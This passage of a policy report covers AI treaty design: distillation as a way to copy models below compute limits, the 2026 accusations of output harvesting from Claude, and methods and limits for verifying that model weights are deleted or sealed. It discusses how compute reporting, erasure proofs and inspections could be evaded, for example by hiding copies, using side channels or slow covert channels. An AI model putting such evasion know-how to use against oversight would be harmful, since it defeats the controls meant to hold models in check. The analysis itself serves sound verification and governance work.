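| 32-billion-weight model after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| The same base model after distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1 itself | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Copying the teacher worked better than reinforcement learning on all three tests, and it probably took less compute. One pass through the 800,000 examples takes a 32-billion-weight student about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, and two or three passes take 1.6 to 2.5 × 10^21. If the reinforcement learning used as many practice answers as R1-Zero's, of the same length, it took around 10^22.

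Reinforcement learning can score higher than 47%, though. In March 2025, Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a model of the same size that relied heavily on reinforcement learning, and it scored 79.5% on AIME. Alibaba didn't publish the data it used to prepare the model for reinforcement learning, so QwQ-32B may have had a teacher model too.

| Student | Examples or method | Student's training FLOP | Share of the 10^22 reporting line |
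|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 7 billion weights | 52,000 | 2.7 × 10^19 at most | 0.3% |
| s1, 32 billion | 1,000 | 2.5 × 10^19 at most | 0.25% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Token-by-token grading | About 2.6 × 10^21 | 26% |
| R1's student, 32 billion | 800,000 | 1.6–2.5 × 10^21 | 16–25% |

An undeclared cluster could also run the teacher to generate the training examples. By the earlier estimate, sixteen H100s running Kimi K2.5 can generate close to 4,000 tokens a second, so 800,000 examples of R1's average length would take about twelve days, or nearly a month with less efficient software. Training the 32-billion-weight student would take another one to five days. Someone with half a million dollars' worth of chips could therefore repeat DeepSeek's experiment with a stronger teacher in a few weeks, without reporting anything.

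### Limits on what a student can learn

Alpaca's tie with its teacher was misleading. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) describes models of up to 13 billion weights that were fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. Paid raters judged them competitive with ChatGPT, but on tests that the training examples did not closely cover, fine-tuning closed little or none of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT. The models had picked up ChatGPT's style but little of its knowledge. Starting from a better base model helped more than adding imitation data.

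A developer who wants a student to have a particular skill can train it on the teacher's answers to problems that need that skill. Both s1 and R1's students improved greatly on the kinds of problems they were trained on. But a developer who wants a student as broadly capable as Kimi K3 has to collect good examples in every field that matters, including long tasks in which the teacher uses tools and recovers from errors.

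The student's size matters too. DeepSeek trained models of four sizes from Alibaba's Qwen family on the same examples:

| Student's weights | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, at AIME, but scored well below it in science. The two smallest students started from versions that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, which inflates their AIME scores. Multi-step calculation seems to fit into a small model more easily than broad scientific knowledge does.

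Most of a student model's knowledge comes from its own pre-training. Alibaba trained the 32-billion-weight base model on about 18 trillion tokens, using roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The s1 run used less than a hundred-thousandth of that compute. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so they probably taught the model to make better use of the mathematics it had already learned. Distillation with so little compute requires a strong base model. Under the draft agreement, nobody could train another one like Alibaba's, but existing copies would remain available.

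Distillation also needs a teacher that is better than the student at something, but the student can sometimes surpass the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* mentions students that outperformed a teacher of the same design. Pistillo and Villalobos describe kickstarting, a related technique in which a student learns from teachers at first and may then surpass them by practising on its own. In the experiment they cite, a kickstarted student matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps and finished 42% ahead of it. But DeepSeek concluded that progress beyond the best existing models would probably still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Under a treaty, distillation would therefore mainly bring other models closer to the best pre-treaty ones. This is reassuring for a drafter who worries about superintelligence,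 but much less so for one who thinks the best pre-treaty models are already dangerous.

### Counting the teacher's computation

A student's training bill leaves out nearly everything that made the student good. How much a treaty counts can change the total more than a thousandfold, as with R1's 32-billion-weight student:

| What the count includes | Approximate FLOP | Result if the draft's limits applied to that total |
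|---|---|---|
| The student's fine-tuning | 2 × 10^21 | No report needed |
| The fine-tuning and the writing of the examples | 2.4 × 10^21 | No report needed |
| Both of these and the teacher's training | 3 × 10^24 | Banned |
| All of these and the student's own pre-training | 6.5 × 10^24 | Banned |

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues for counting everything a developer spends on a project, including the training of a teacher model. It warns that developers will otherwise move as much work as they can into whatever the rules exempt. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developers reported a cost of under $6 million, excluding the cost of the R1 model that helped teach it.

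The principle is sound, but V3 is a weaker example than it seemed in early 2025. Turning V3 into the released R1 cost only $294,000. If the internal version of R1 that taught V3 cost about the same, including it would raise V3's cost by about 5%. Leaving out the teacher's cost matters far more for a small student, because the teacher may have cost thousands of times as much as the student's fine-tuning.

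Casper and colleagues exempt open resources that a developer gets free from somebody else. They say that tracing the computation behind every downloaded model would often be impossible, and that anyone can use such models. They would still count a developer's own model if the developer had released the weights within about six months before the new project, so that nobody could exempt half-finished work by publishing it.

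This exception is reasonable for the domestic laws Casper and colleagues had in mind, which mostly determine who gets extra scrutiny. In a treaty, it would exempt the teachers that are hardest to control. DeepSeek would have had to count R1's training towards its students, but another developer who downloaded R1 and trained an identical student would not. Casper and colleagues also propose a separate threshold for cost, which would partly address the use of paid teachers. Alpaca's examples cost about five times as much as its training, and an auditor can check an invoice more easily than the computation behind somebody else's model.

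Pistillo and Villalobos worry that a company could train a large teacher model, keep it private, and sell only a student small enough to avoid regulation. They propose that a regulator either apply the full rules to any student, however small, whose teacher was above the threshold, or assume that distillation reduces computation by up to a factor of ten and adjust the student's threshold accordingly.

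The draft agreement would ban training new teachers above 10^24 FLOP, so the hidden teacher would have to be either a model trained illegally or a pre-treaty model. Using a pre-treaty model would be lawful, so a company could keep its strongest unreleased model from before the treaty and use it to train new students for years.

The draft bans models above the threshold, so applying the full rules to every student model would make every student of DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K3 illegal, including a half-hour university experiment like s1. Inspectors would also have to find out where each student's training text came from. So much text on the internet now comes from AI models that a developer could train on a large teacher's answers without meaning to.

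A tenfold adjustment would be easier to apply. Students trained from scratch would have a limit of 10^23 FLOP, and the reporting threshold for all students would fall to 10^21. R1's 32-billion-weight student would then need approval, although s1 and Alpaca would not. But the evidence for a factor of ten is thin. Pistillo and Villalobos derive it largely from students about ten times smaller than their teachers, and size doesn't determine how much computation training takes. In the one comparison they plot, the best distilled models match others with 60% less computation, a factor of only 2.5. Another example they cite used 50 times less computation. They say better estimates would need experiments designed for the purpose.

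*Distillation Scaling Laws*, by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), comes closer to such an experiment. They trained many students and teachers of different sizes and found that distillation's advantage over ordinary training depends on whether the teacher already exists. If a developer would have to train a teacher for a single student, spending all the computation on the student usually works better. If the teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training until the student's training computation passes a threshold, which is higher for larger students. A treaty that bans large training runs but leaves old models in use creates the conditions in which distillation works better than ordinary training.

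Little of this counts under the draft's wording, because Scher and colleagues include only computation that optimises a model's weights. A teacher that writes examples doesn't change any weights, and its training was a separate run that may have ended years earlier, so only the student's training counts. Token-by-token grading may be an exception, since the teacher runs as part of the student's training, which couldn't continue without it.

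Inspectors could learn more about runs above 10^22 FLOP, because developers would have to open all their training data and code to the treaty's technical body. Inspectors could ask which model had written the data and refuse a run if the teacher worried them. But all four students in the table of training costs fall below that threshold. To cover them, a drafter could require developers to declare any teacher above 10^24 FLOP, whatever the size of the student's run. Among developers who own their chips and use a public teacher, though, probably only the honest ones would comply.

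### The accusations of 2026

Most of the political argument about distillation concerns Chinese companies and closed American models. Just Security reports that in February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs. That month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in breach of its terms. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting about 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Anthropic gave much higher figures in September, which are collected in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

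| Company accused | Period or date of Anthropic's account | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 account | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 account | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 account | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
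| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |

ThePrint adds that the traffic attributed to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. It also reports that Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing some of their customers' conversations to Claude and training on its replies.

The US government also began accusing Chinese companies over the summer. On 22 July, Trump technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic, in a case concerning Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said that Moonshot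 had used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

China's commerce ministry said the American charges had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). In the best-known reply from Moonshot, the employee Randy Xian jokingly congratulated the company on training a new frontier model in fifteen days. K3 had launched about two weeks after Fable 5 became public on 1 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him and outside experts who called the accusation political and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

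Xian's timing argument is a good objection to the claim that K3 as a whole came from Fable 5, since nobody could pre-train a model of that size in two weeks. It doesn't rule out a late round of fine-tuning. If each of the 23 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot contained 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, training K3 on all of them once would take about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. Around 140 H100s could do that in fifteen days. Most of the exchanges probably involved older Claude models, and a useful selection would be much smaller. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, so someone seems to have harvested outputs from its newest models.

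The number of exchanges is the best-supported part of the accusations, because Anthropic can count requests to its own service. Outsiders have to trust its judgement about who sent them, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and wants tighter chip controls against them. Its evidence that the purpose was distillation is strongest for MiniMax, which it says it caught before MiniMax released the model being trained. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within a day. A company that only wanted a coding assistant might also have switched, but probably not on such a scale.

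The accusers' claims about how much the data contributed go far beyond the evidence they present. Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy, basing this largely on the scale of the campaigns.

The number of exchanges is poor evidence either way. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges, at the same guess of 5,000 tokens each, amount to less than 1% of K2's pre-training text. But s1 improved greatly with 1,000 examples, so a small amount of data can matter a lot at the end of training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February account equal less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to train R1's student models, and its own models wrote most of those examples.

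The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI and Anthropic released these in August and September 2025, long after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. They also list gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and use, among the models that Moonshot distilled.

To measure the contribution, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American data, much as DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on one base model. The accused companies could do this but have no reason to publish the result. Until someone publishes such a comparison, "the core" and "no basis in fact" are both claims by interested parties.

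The answer affects how much a treaty would gain by restricting access to closed American models. If Chinese developers depend heavily on those models, the restriction would slow them down considerably, and the gap between open and closed models might widen. If distillation is only a useful supplement, the restriction would change little. The controlled experiments show that distillation can transfer valuable skills, so premise 4 of the argument against input limits doesn't depend on who is right about Kimi K3.

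Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so restricting chips also restricts distillation. This is plausible for a model like K3, because training it on 151 million exchanges of 5,000 tokens each would take almost 5 × 10^23 FLOP, well over the draft's post-training limit. But a university laboratory has enough chips to train a student model the size of s1.

### Protecting the teacher

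A company that keeps its weights private sees every question and decides what to send back. It can return text without probabilities, which rules out the most informative distillation methods. It can hide the model's reasoning, as OpenAI has done since o1 by showing users only a summary, so that a student model can train on the answer but not on the steps that led to it. It can also look for customers who send huge numbers of similar questions about one skill and end their access.

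According to EconoTimes, Anthropic reported in October that its new safeguards cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%, while its classifiers blocked fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. Even a 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek used to train R1's student models.

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani et al., 2025) presents a more systematic method, which changes the teacher model's choice of tokens so that its reasoning still leads to an answer but makes worse training data. Stronger protection makes the teacher less accurate. If a company mistakes an honest customer for a distiller, that customer gets a worse answer without knowing it.

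These measures can make distillation slower and more expensive, but they can't prevent it completely, because a good answer to a hard question is a good training example. Government restrictions short of a ban would probably also have limited effect, according to an essay in Lawfare. The essay argues that export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models would probably have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they kept nearly everyone from using the models. The government has since dropped those controls. A treaty could be stricter than a company that needs customers, for example by allowing a closed model to run only for a few approved purposes.

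None of this works for a teacher with public weights. Anyone who downloads Kimi K2.5 can run it on their own machine, where no provider can count the questions, hide the reasoning or change the answers. They get the full probabilities for every token, so they can use every distillation method. A licence can forbid training other models on the output, but the developer cannot see whether anyone obeys it.

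Even if every copy of a teacher model disappeared, anyone who had saved a large collection of its outputs could still use them to train a student. Researchers have already published such collections of R1's solutions for others to train on. A set of 800,000 examples at R1's average length is ordinary text and takes up roughly 17 GB, about one thirty-fifth the size of K2.5's published files.

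## Checking that weights have been deleted or locked away

A state that promises a rival to delete a model might have to prove any of three claims:

1. A particular device no longer holds the weights.
2. Every known copy is gone.
3. No unknown copy exists.

An inspector can confirm that a device doesn't hold the weights by checking that other data fills its entire memory, which leaves no room for them. Checking every known copy means repeating this for each device on a list, which is slow and expensive but needs no new method. This method can't rule out unknown copies, because an inspector would have to find and examine every disk in the world that could hold the file. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so inspectors can't detect a hidden copy by looking for missing stock. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no hidden copy exists, since even a model as large as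 Kimi K3 fits on a portable drive.

Watching what a country's companies offer the public doesn't help much. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that such checks would miss AI that runs out of public view, such as a large disinformation operation or unsafe research.

### Proofs of secure erasure

An inspector can't rely on a device's own list of files, because the operator controls the software that produces it. In a proof of secure erasure, the inspector instead chooses enough data to fill the device's whole memory. The operator stores the data, and the inspector then asks for pieces of it from random locations. Random data can't be compressed, so an operator who secretly kept the weights must have left out some of the inspector's data. If the missing part is a fraction *f* of the memory and the inspector makes *r* requests, then:

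chance of escaping detection = (1 − *f*)^*r*

Kimi K2.5's 595 GB of weights would take up about 4% of a server with 15 TB of storage. A hundred requests would detect the missing space 98% of the time, and two hundred would almost always detect it.

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) traces the method to 2010, when researchers proposed it for clearing malware from cheap connected devices. In that version, the inspector sends all the data over the network, which is slow for AI hardware. According to *Memory Wipes*, samdorey's description of tests by the engineering firm Amodo Design, sending the 500 TB that a full rack of servers can hold would take two to three hours.

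The inspector can save this time by sending a short seed from which the server computes the data itself. But the operator could then keep the weights, throw the data away, and recompute whichever piece the inspector asks for. Newer protocols prevent this by making each stored value depend on earlier ones:

L(*n*) = H(*n* ‖ L(*p*₁) ‖ … ‖ L(*p*ₖ))

L(*n*) is the value stored at location *n*, H is a hash function, *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the earlier locations that this value depends on, and ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. To recompute a missing value, the operator first has to recompute the values it depends on. The inspector sets a time limit long enough to read a stored value but too short to rebuild one. The processor Amodo tested could compute about 40,900 hashes within a limit of one millisecond, so the engineers designed the data to make rebuilding any value take at least 65,536 hashes.

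This protection requires a lot of extra computation, because the server must compute many values that it doesn't keep. In Amodo's first design, filling 130 GiB would have taken 61 hours. Dividing the memory into small chunks made this much faster, and samdorey estimates 43 minutes for the working memory of a GB200 compute tray, a server with four of Nvidia's AI chips. Disks are the bottleneck, since Amodo's test drive averaged only 160 MiB per second, and filling 15 TB at that speed would take more than a day.

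The operator also has to wipe every connected device at the same time. Otherwise, it could move the weights from a device not yet wiped to one that the inspector has already checked. Moving K3's files over a 400-gigabit link would take about half a minute.

The wipe always leaves some memory untouched, because the server needs a minimal operating system and drivers to carry it out. The engineers expect to get this remainder below 1 GiB per server. But a cluster of 100,000 chips has 25,000 such trays, and a gigabyte on each would be enough for about 17 copies of K3. An inspector would therefore have to compare the remaining memory with a known copy of the operating system, a check that Gil-Pons and colleagues call memory attestation.

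The technique works, but it has been demonstrated only on small devices so far. Gil-Pons and colleagues ran seven protocols on three microcontrollers, the largest of which had 440 kilobytes of memory. Amodo has wiped a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer, including more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of working memory. The GB200 figure is extrapolated from speeds measured on other hardware.

Most of the older protocols also assume that the device can't get outside help during the test. In a data centre, a neighbouring server could hold the inspector's data and pass it along. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes detecting this by timing the replies, since a server reads its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds but needs one or two microseconds to fetch data from another server. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that an inspector could measure this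 difference over a data centre's network. Unplugging the network cables would be simpler.

Scher and Thiergart observe that physical access can often replace technical methods, so inspectors who can enter the building may not need proofs of erasure. An AI server's working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so the operator could switch off the servers and shred the disks while inspectors watch, and keep the far more expensive chips. Shredding also prevents anyone from recovering traces of old data in a laboratory, which erasure protocols are not designed to stop. Inspectors would still have to deal with small permanent memories in network equipment.

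### Commitments, logs and sealed custody

Even when a device is wiped perfectly, inspectors learn only what that device holds at that moment. To know which devices to wipe, they need a record of which weights existed and where they went.

| Technique | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of secure erasure | This device held only the inspector's data at the time of the test | Copies on other devices |
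| Cryptographic commitment | The developer had this exact file by a certain date | Whether anyone copied it |
| Log of the whole training run | The declared chips produced these models and checkpoints | Copies made outside the log |
| Sealed custody | This copy has stayed in place since the sealing | Copies made earlier |
| Proof of unlearning | The developer followed an agreed procedure to remove the influence of some training data | Whether the old weights still exist |

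A cryptographic commitment can be as simple as a hash of the weight file, which the developer hands over while keeping the file itself secret. When the developer later produces the file, inspectors can check it against the hash, test that it is the capable model and not a decoy, and watch the operator erase it. The commitment has to come early to be useful. One treaty rule that Cankaya suggests would require developers to commit to every checkpoint and to the training data used between checkpoints.

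Inspectors could use these commitments to check a training log by picking two neighbouring checkpoints, repeating the training between them in a secure facility, and seeing whether the result matches the second. Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre could also account for its chips' time, to show that too few hours were left for an undeclared training run. Both methods give good evidence of how many models a site has trained but poor evidence of how many copies exist, because copying a model uses almost no chip time.

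Two states might prefer to lock a model away, perhaps because they expect to need it later. The developer could encrypt the weights, give each state a share of the key that is useless without the other, and store the disk under seals and cameras that both states control. Neither state could then secretly use that copy. But each would have to trust that nobody had made an unencrypted copy beforehand or kept the whole key, which is only a few dozen bytes long.

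Proofs of "unlearning" address a different problem, which is how a person can check that a company has removed their data from a model. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) explains that comparing the weights before and after can't settle this, because a model can end up with identical weights with or without a given example. In the paper's protocol, the company proves cryptographically that it trained the model on a certain dataset, that it then ran an agreed procedure to remove the example's influence, and that the new dataset doesn't contain the example.

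Such proofs have become easier to produce. *ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) produced one for an image model in about two hours. It proved that the owner had set chosen weights to zero and adjusted the rest according to a fixed rule. In both cases the updated model remains in use, and nothing stops the owner from saving the old file first. For a treaty, such a proof would show at most that a modified model exists alongside the original.

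### Barnett's argument that deletion can't be verified

Barnett's August 2026 paper calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem" for several reasons. Training a leading model involves many copies of the weights on many chips, along with numerous checkpoints. The files are easy to copy because they are only around a terabyte. Developers might extract weights from supposedly secure hardware through side channels, which are physical traces of a computation such as a chip's power use. And even if a government starts watching a developer closely, someone may have moved a copy elsewhere before the monitoring began.

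Deletion would be easiest to verify for a model that a single developer trains at one closed site, under foreign inspection from the first day, and never releases. Most of Barnett's difficulties would be smaller in this case. The inspectors would know which chips had held the weights and where every declared checkpoint was stored, and they could have the operator wipe or switch off everything at once. No copy could have left before monitoring began, because the weights did not yet exist.

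Cankaya suggests putting a device on every cable into the site to record hashes of all traffic. Inspectors could later demand the original data behind a random sample of the hashes and examine it in a sealed room. Guards would check who carried equipment in or out, and sensors would detect radio signals and sound. The model's size would also help the inspectors. If an operator still found a hidden channel carrying 1,000 bits per second, sending K3's files through it would take almost 400 years. At a million bits per second, it would take less than five months, so inspectors would have to keep hidden channels very slow. They would also have to stop anyone from leaving with a disk.

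The hardest remaining problem is preventing the developer itself from getting a copy out. Barnett points out that side-channel attacks would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. Cankaya concedes that a state could also rehearse its attack on a replica of the monitored site and try it on the real one only when it worked reliably.

Cankaya's answer is deterrence. A state that wants to keep its cheating secret will hold back if the probability of detection times the harm it would suffer if caught exceeds the expected gain. This works well against a secret training run, because the cheater has to avoid detection for weeks while inspectors take repeated samples. It works less well against copying, because the cheater may need to succeed only once and can then store the copy for years without doing anything an inspector could notice. The expected gain would also be very large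 if every other copy of the model were gone.

In this favourable case, inspectors could be fairly confident that no copy survived, but Barnett is right that they couldn't prove it. Although this falls short of his standard, a government worried mainly about fraud could accept the small remaining risk.

The favourable case also excludes the models that matter most here, those trained before the treaty. Foreign inspectors will not have watched their training from the first day unless governments arrange this before they agree on the treaty itself. The draft agreement would ban the largest new training runs, so the models whose deletion inspectors could check best would mostly be weaker than those already in circulation.

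Confirming that an existing private model has been deleted or locked away depends heavily on how well the developer protected it before the treaty. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes 38 ways to steal weights and five levels of security against them, of which only the highest is meant to withstand the most capable states. A developer well below that level can't honestly assure anyone that it holds the only copies, even if it has never shared the model. Better security now would let a treaty control more models through orders to their developers.

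Inspectors would probably learn more about hidden copies from people than from equipment. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, and note strong precedents for both. An employee can report a forgotten backup that no scan of the declared servers would find. But keeping a secret copy takes far fewer people than a secret training run, perhaps only one, so there may be nobody to report it.

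### Orders to destroy or recall a model

Since 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to destroy models they trained on unlawfully obtained data. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) lists five cases up to the end of 2023, beginning with Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested data from Facebook users.

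The second case concerned Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app and used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC's January 2021 *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from the app's users. "In whole or in part" is useful wording for treaty drafters because it covers modified versions as well as the original file. It may also cover a student model whose teacher was trained on the photos.

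Everalbum had to prove the destruction with a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had to file a compliance report after a year and keep records for the FTC to inspect. The agency could interview willing employees or pose as a customer, but the order did not require a technical test of the company's computers. The company, by then called Paravision, confirmed in its compliance report that it had deleted the models. Mintz concludes from this that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms, though the evidence it relies on is the company's own sworn word.

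WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo faced a similar case. They ran a weight-management app for children and had collected the children's data without proper parental consent. According to the FTC (2022), a court approved the settlement on 3 March 2022. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Childrens Personal Information* (2022) quotes the terms, which again gave the companies 90 days to destroy the affected models and required a sworn statement as proof.

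Sworn statements work reasonably well for domestic companies, since an executive could go to prison for signing a false one and a disgruntled engineer could expose it. They would be much less reliable between states, because a government that wanted to keep a model could order its officials to sign false ones.

These orders also bind only certain people. Everalbum's order covered the company, its successors, employees and agents, and anyone acting with them who had received notice of it. A customer who had independently kept a copy of the software would normally fall outside it. The order also allowed Everalbum to keep material that another law required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit, as long as it declared what it had kept. A treaty would need a similar exception for inspectors' own evidence, and any copies kept under an exception would have to be guarded.

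Data and models can spread far before a regulator acts, as a 2026 case illustrates. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave about three million user photos to the AI company Clarifai, which trained face-recognition models on them. The FTC settled with OkCupid only in March 2026, after Clarifai had kept the material for years. Clarifai then cooperated, certifying to the agency on 7 April that it had deleted the photos and the models, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) adds that the FTC hadn't accused Clarifai of wrongdoing.

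The FTC may also use the remedy less often in future. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that, on the day of the OkCupid settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said deleting data and algorithms is seen as one of "the more extreme measures", though he kept all options open.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, regardless of how the developer obtained its data. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers who refuse up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the European market, including American and Chinese companies.

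Nothing in Article 93 of the Act expressly requires a provider to destroy the weights of a recalled model. The Act defines recall only for AI systems, which are finished products that contain a model. Recalling a system means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. Anthropic could probably comply with a recall by cutting off its European customers while keeping the weights on servers in the United States. Moonshot could take down its official downloads of K3, but it couldn't retrieve the copies people had already made.

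| Who holds a copy | FTC order like Everalbum's | Article 93 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes, if American law reaches it | Yes, if it supplies the European market |
| A cloud company that hosts the model | Only if it acts together with the developer and knows of the order | Not directly, but national authorities can act against products built on the model |
| A customer with its own copy | Usually not | The same as for a cloud company |
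| Someone who downloaded the model for private use | No | No |
| A foreign army or intelligence agency | No | No |

A treaty could fill some of these gaps, because its members could pass laws that ban anyone in their territory from keeping a listed model. Such laws would make keeping a copy risky, but they wouldn't help inspectors find one.

### Lessons from uranium and chemical weapons

South Africa is the most encouraging precedent for checking a country's past. It built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but didn't admit to the bombs until March 1993. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then had to judge whether the country had declared all its highly enriched uranium, including what it had produced years before they arrived. They examined old operating records, measured the remaining material, and eventually concluded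 that the declared amount was consistent with what the country's enrichment plant could have produced.

They could do this because enrichment doesn't create or destroy uranium. It separates natural uranium, the feed, into a small amount of product rich in the isotope uranium-235 and a large amount of waste with less of it. The uranium-235 that goes in must equal the uranium-235 that comes out:

*F* × *x_F* = *P* × *x_P* + *W* × *x_W*

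*F*, *P* and *W* are the masses of feed, product and waste, and each *x* is the share of uranium-235 in that material. Since *F* = *P* + *W*, an inspector who knows the feed and can measure the three shares can work out how much product there should be:

*P* = *F* × (*x_F* − *x_W*) ÷ (*x_P* − *x_W*)

Suppose a plant starts with 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains 0.711% uranium-235, and enriches its product to 90%. It must have made about 458 kg of product if its waste contains 0.30% uranium-235, or about 514 kg if the waste contains 0.25%. The difference is about 55 kg, roughly what South Africa put into one bomb. Even though the inspectors could rely on a physical law, they also needed good measurements, thousands of records and a government that wanted them to succeed.

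No such equation exists for model weights. Inspectors can estimate how much training a site could have done from its chips and electricity use, much as they could estimate the output of an enrichment plant. But a training run can result in one copy of the weights or a million, with nearly the same electricity use.

The destruction of chemical weapons is a better precedent for dealing with known copies. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors monitored their destruction by weight and type at designated plants. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks on 7 July 2023. Destroying all the stocks took 26 years from the convention's entry into force, largely because the agents were dangerous to burn or neutralise, whereas wiping the declared copies of a model would take days.

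But destroying every declared weapon didn't prove that a country had declared them all. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. In April 2017, an attack with sarin, a nerve agent, killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the United Nations and the convention's own inspectorate held the Syrian government responsible. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017. Less than six months later, somebody used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed the Russian state. Outsiders can't always tell whether a government kept such agents back or made new ones, but the inspectors' certificates didn't rule out either possibility.

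A hidden chemical stockpile also has limits that hidden weights lack. Sarin degrades in storage, needs special containers, and can be used only once. A state that kept one disk containing a banned model could make a thousand working copies in an afternoon.

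## Choosing the rule for models trained before the treaty

A state can defeat an order to delete a model by hiding one disk, so drafters need a rule for old models that does some good even if hidden copies exist. There are five main candidates, and a treaty could apply different rules to different models depending on who holds the weights.

| Rule | What it needs | What it costs | Holders it suits |
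|---|---|---|---|
| Allow use, cap further training | Inspectors who can detect large training runs | Everything the models can already do stays available | Anyone who downloaded public weights |
| Allow only listed models | Tests of every model, and checks on what hosts run | Users' privacy, and a delay for each new version | Developers and cloud companies that serve customers |
| Seal the strongest models in custody | A jointly guarded site, and control of the weights before copies spread | Lost trade secrets, and compensation for owners | A single developer, especially one with unreleased models |
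| Require deletion | A full list of copies, and inspectors at every device | Permanent loss of the model for those who comply | A single developer with few copies |
| Leave old models alone and prepare for their effects | Money and time to build defences | Harm from attacks that come before the defences | Downloaders, thieves, and owners of small models |

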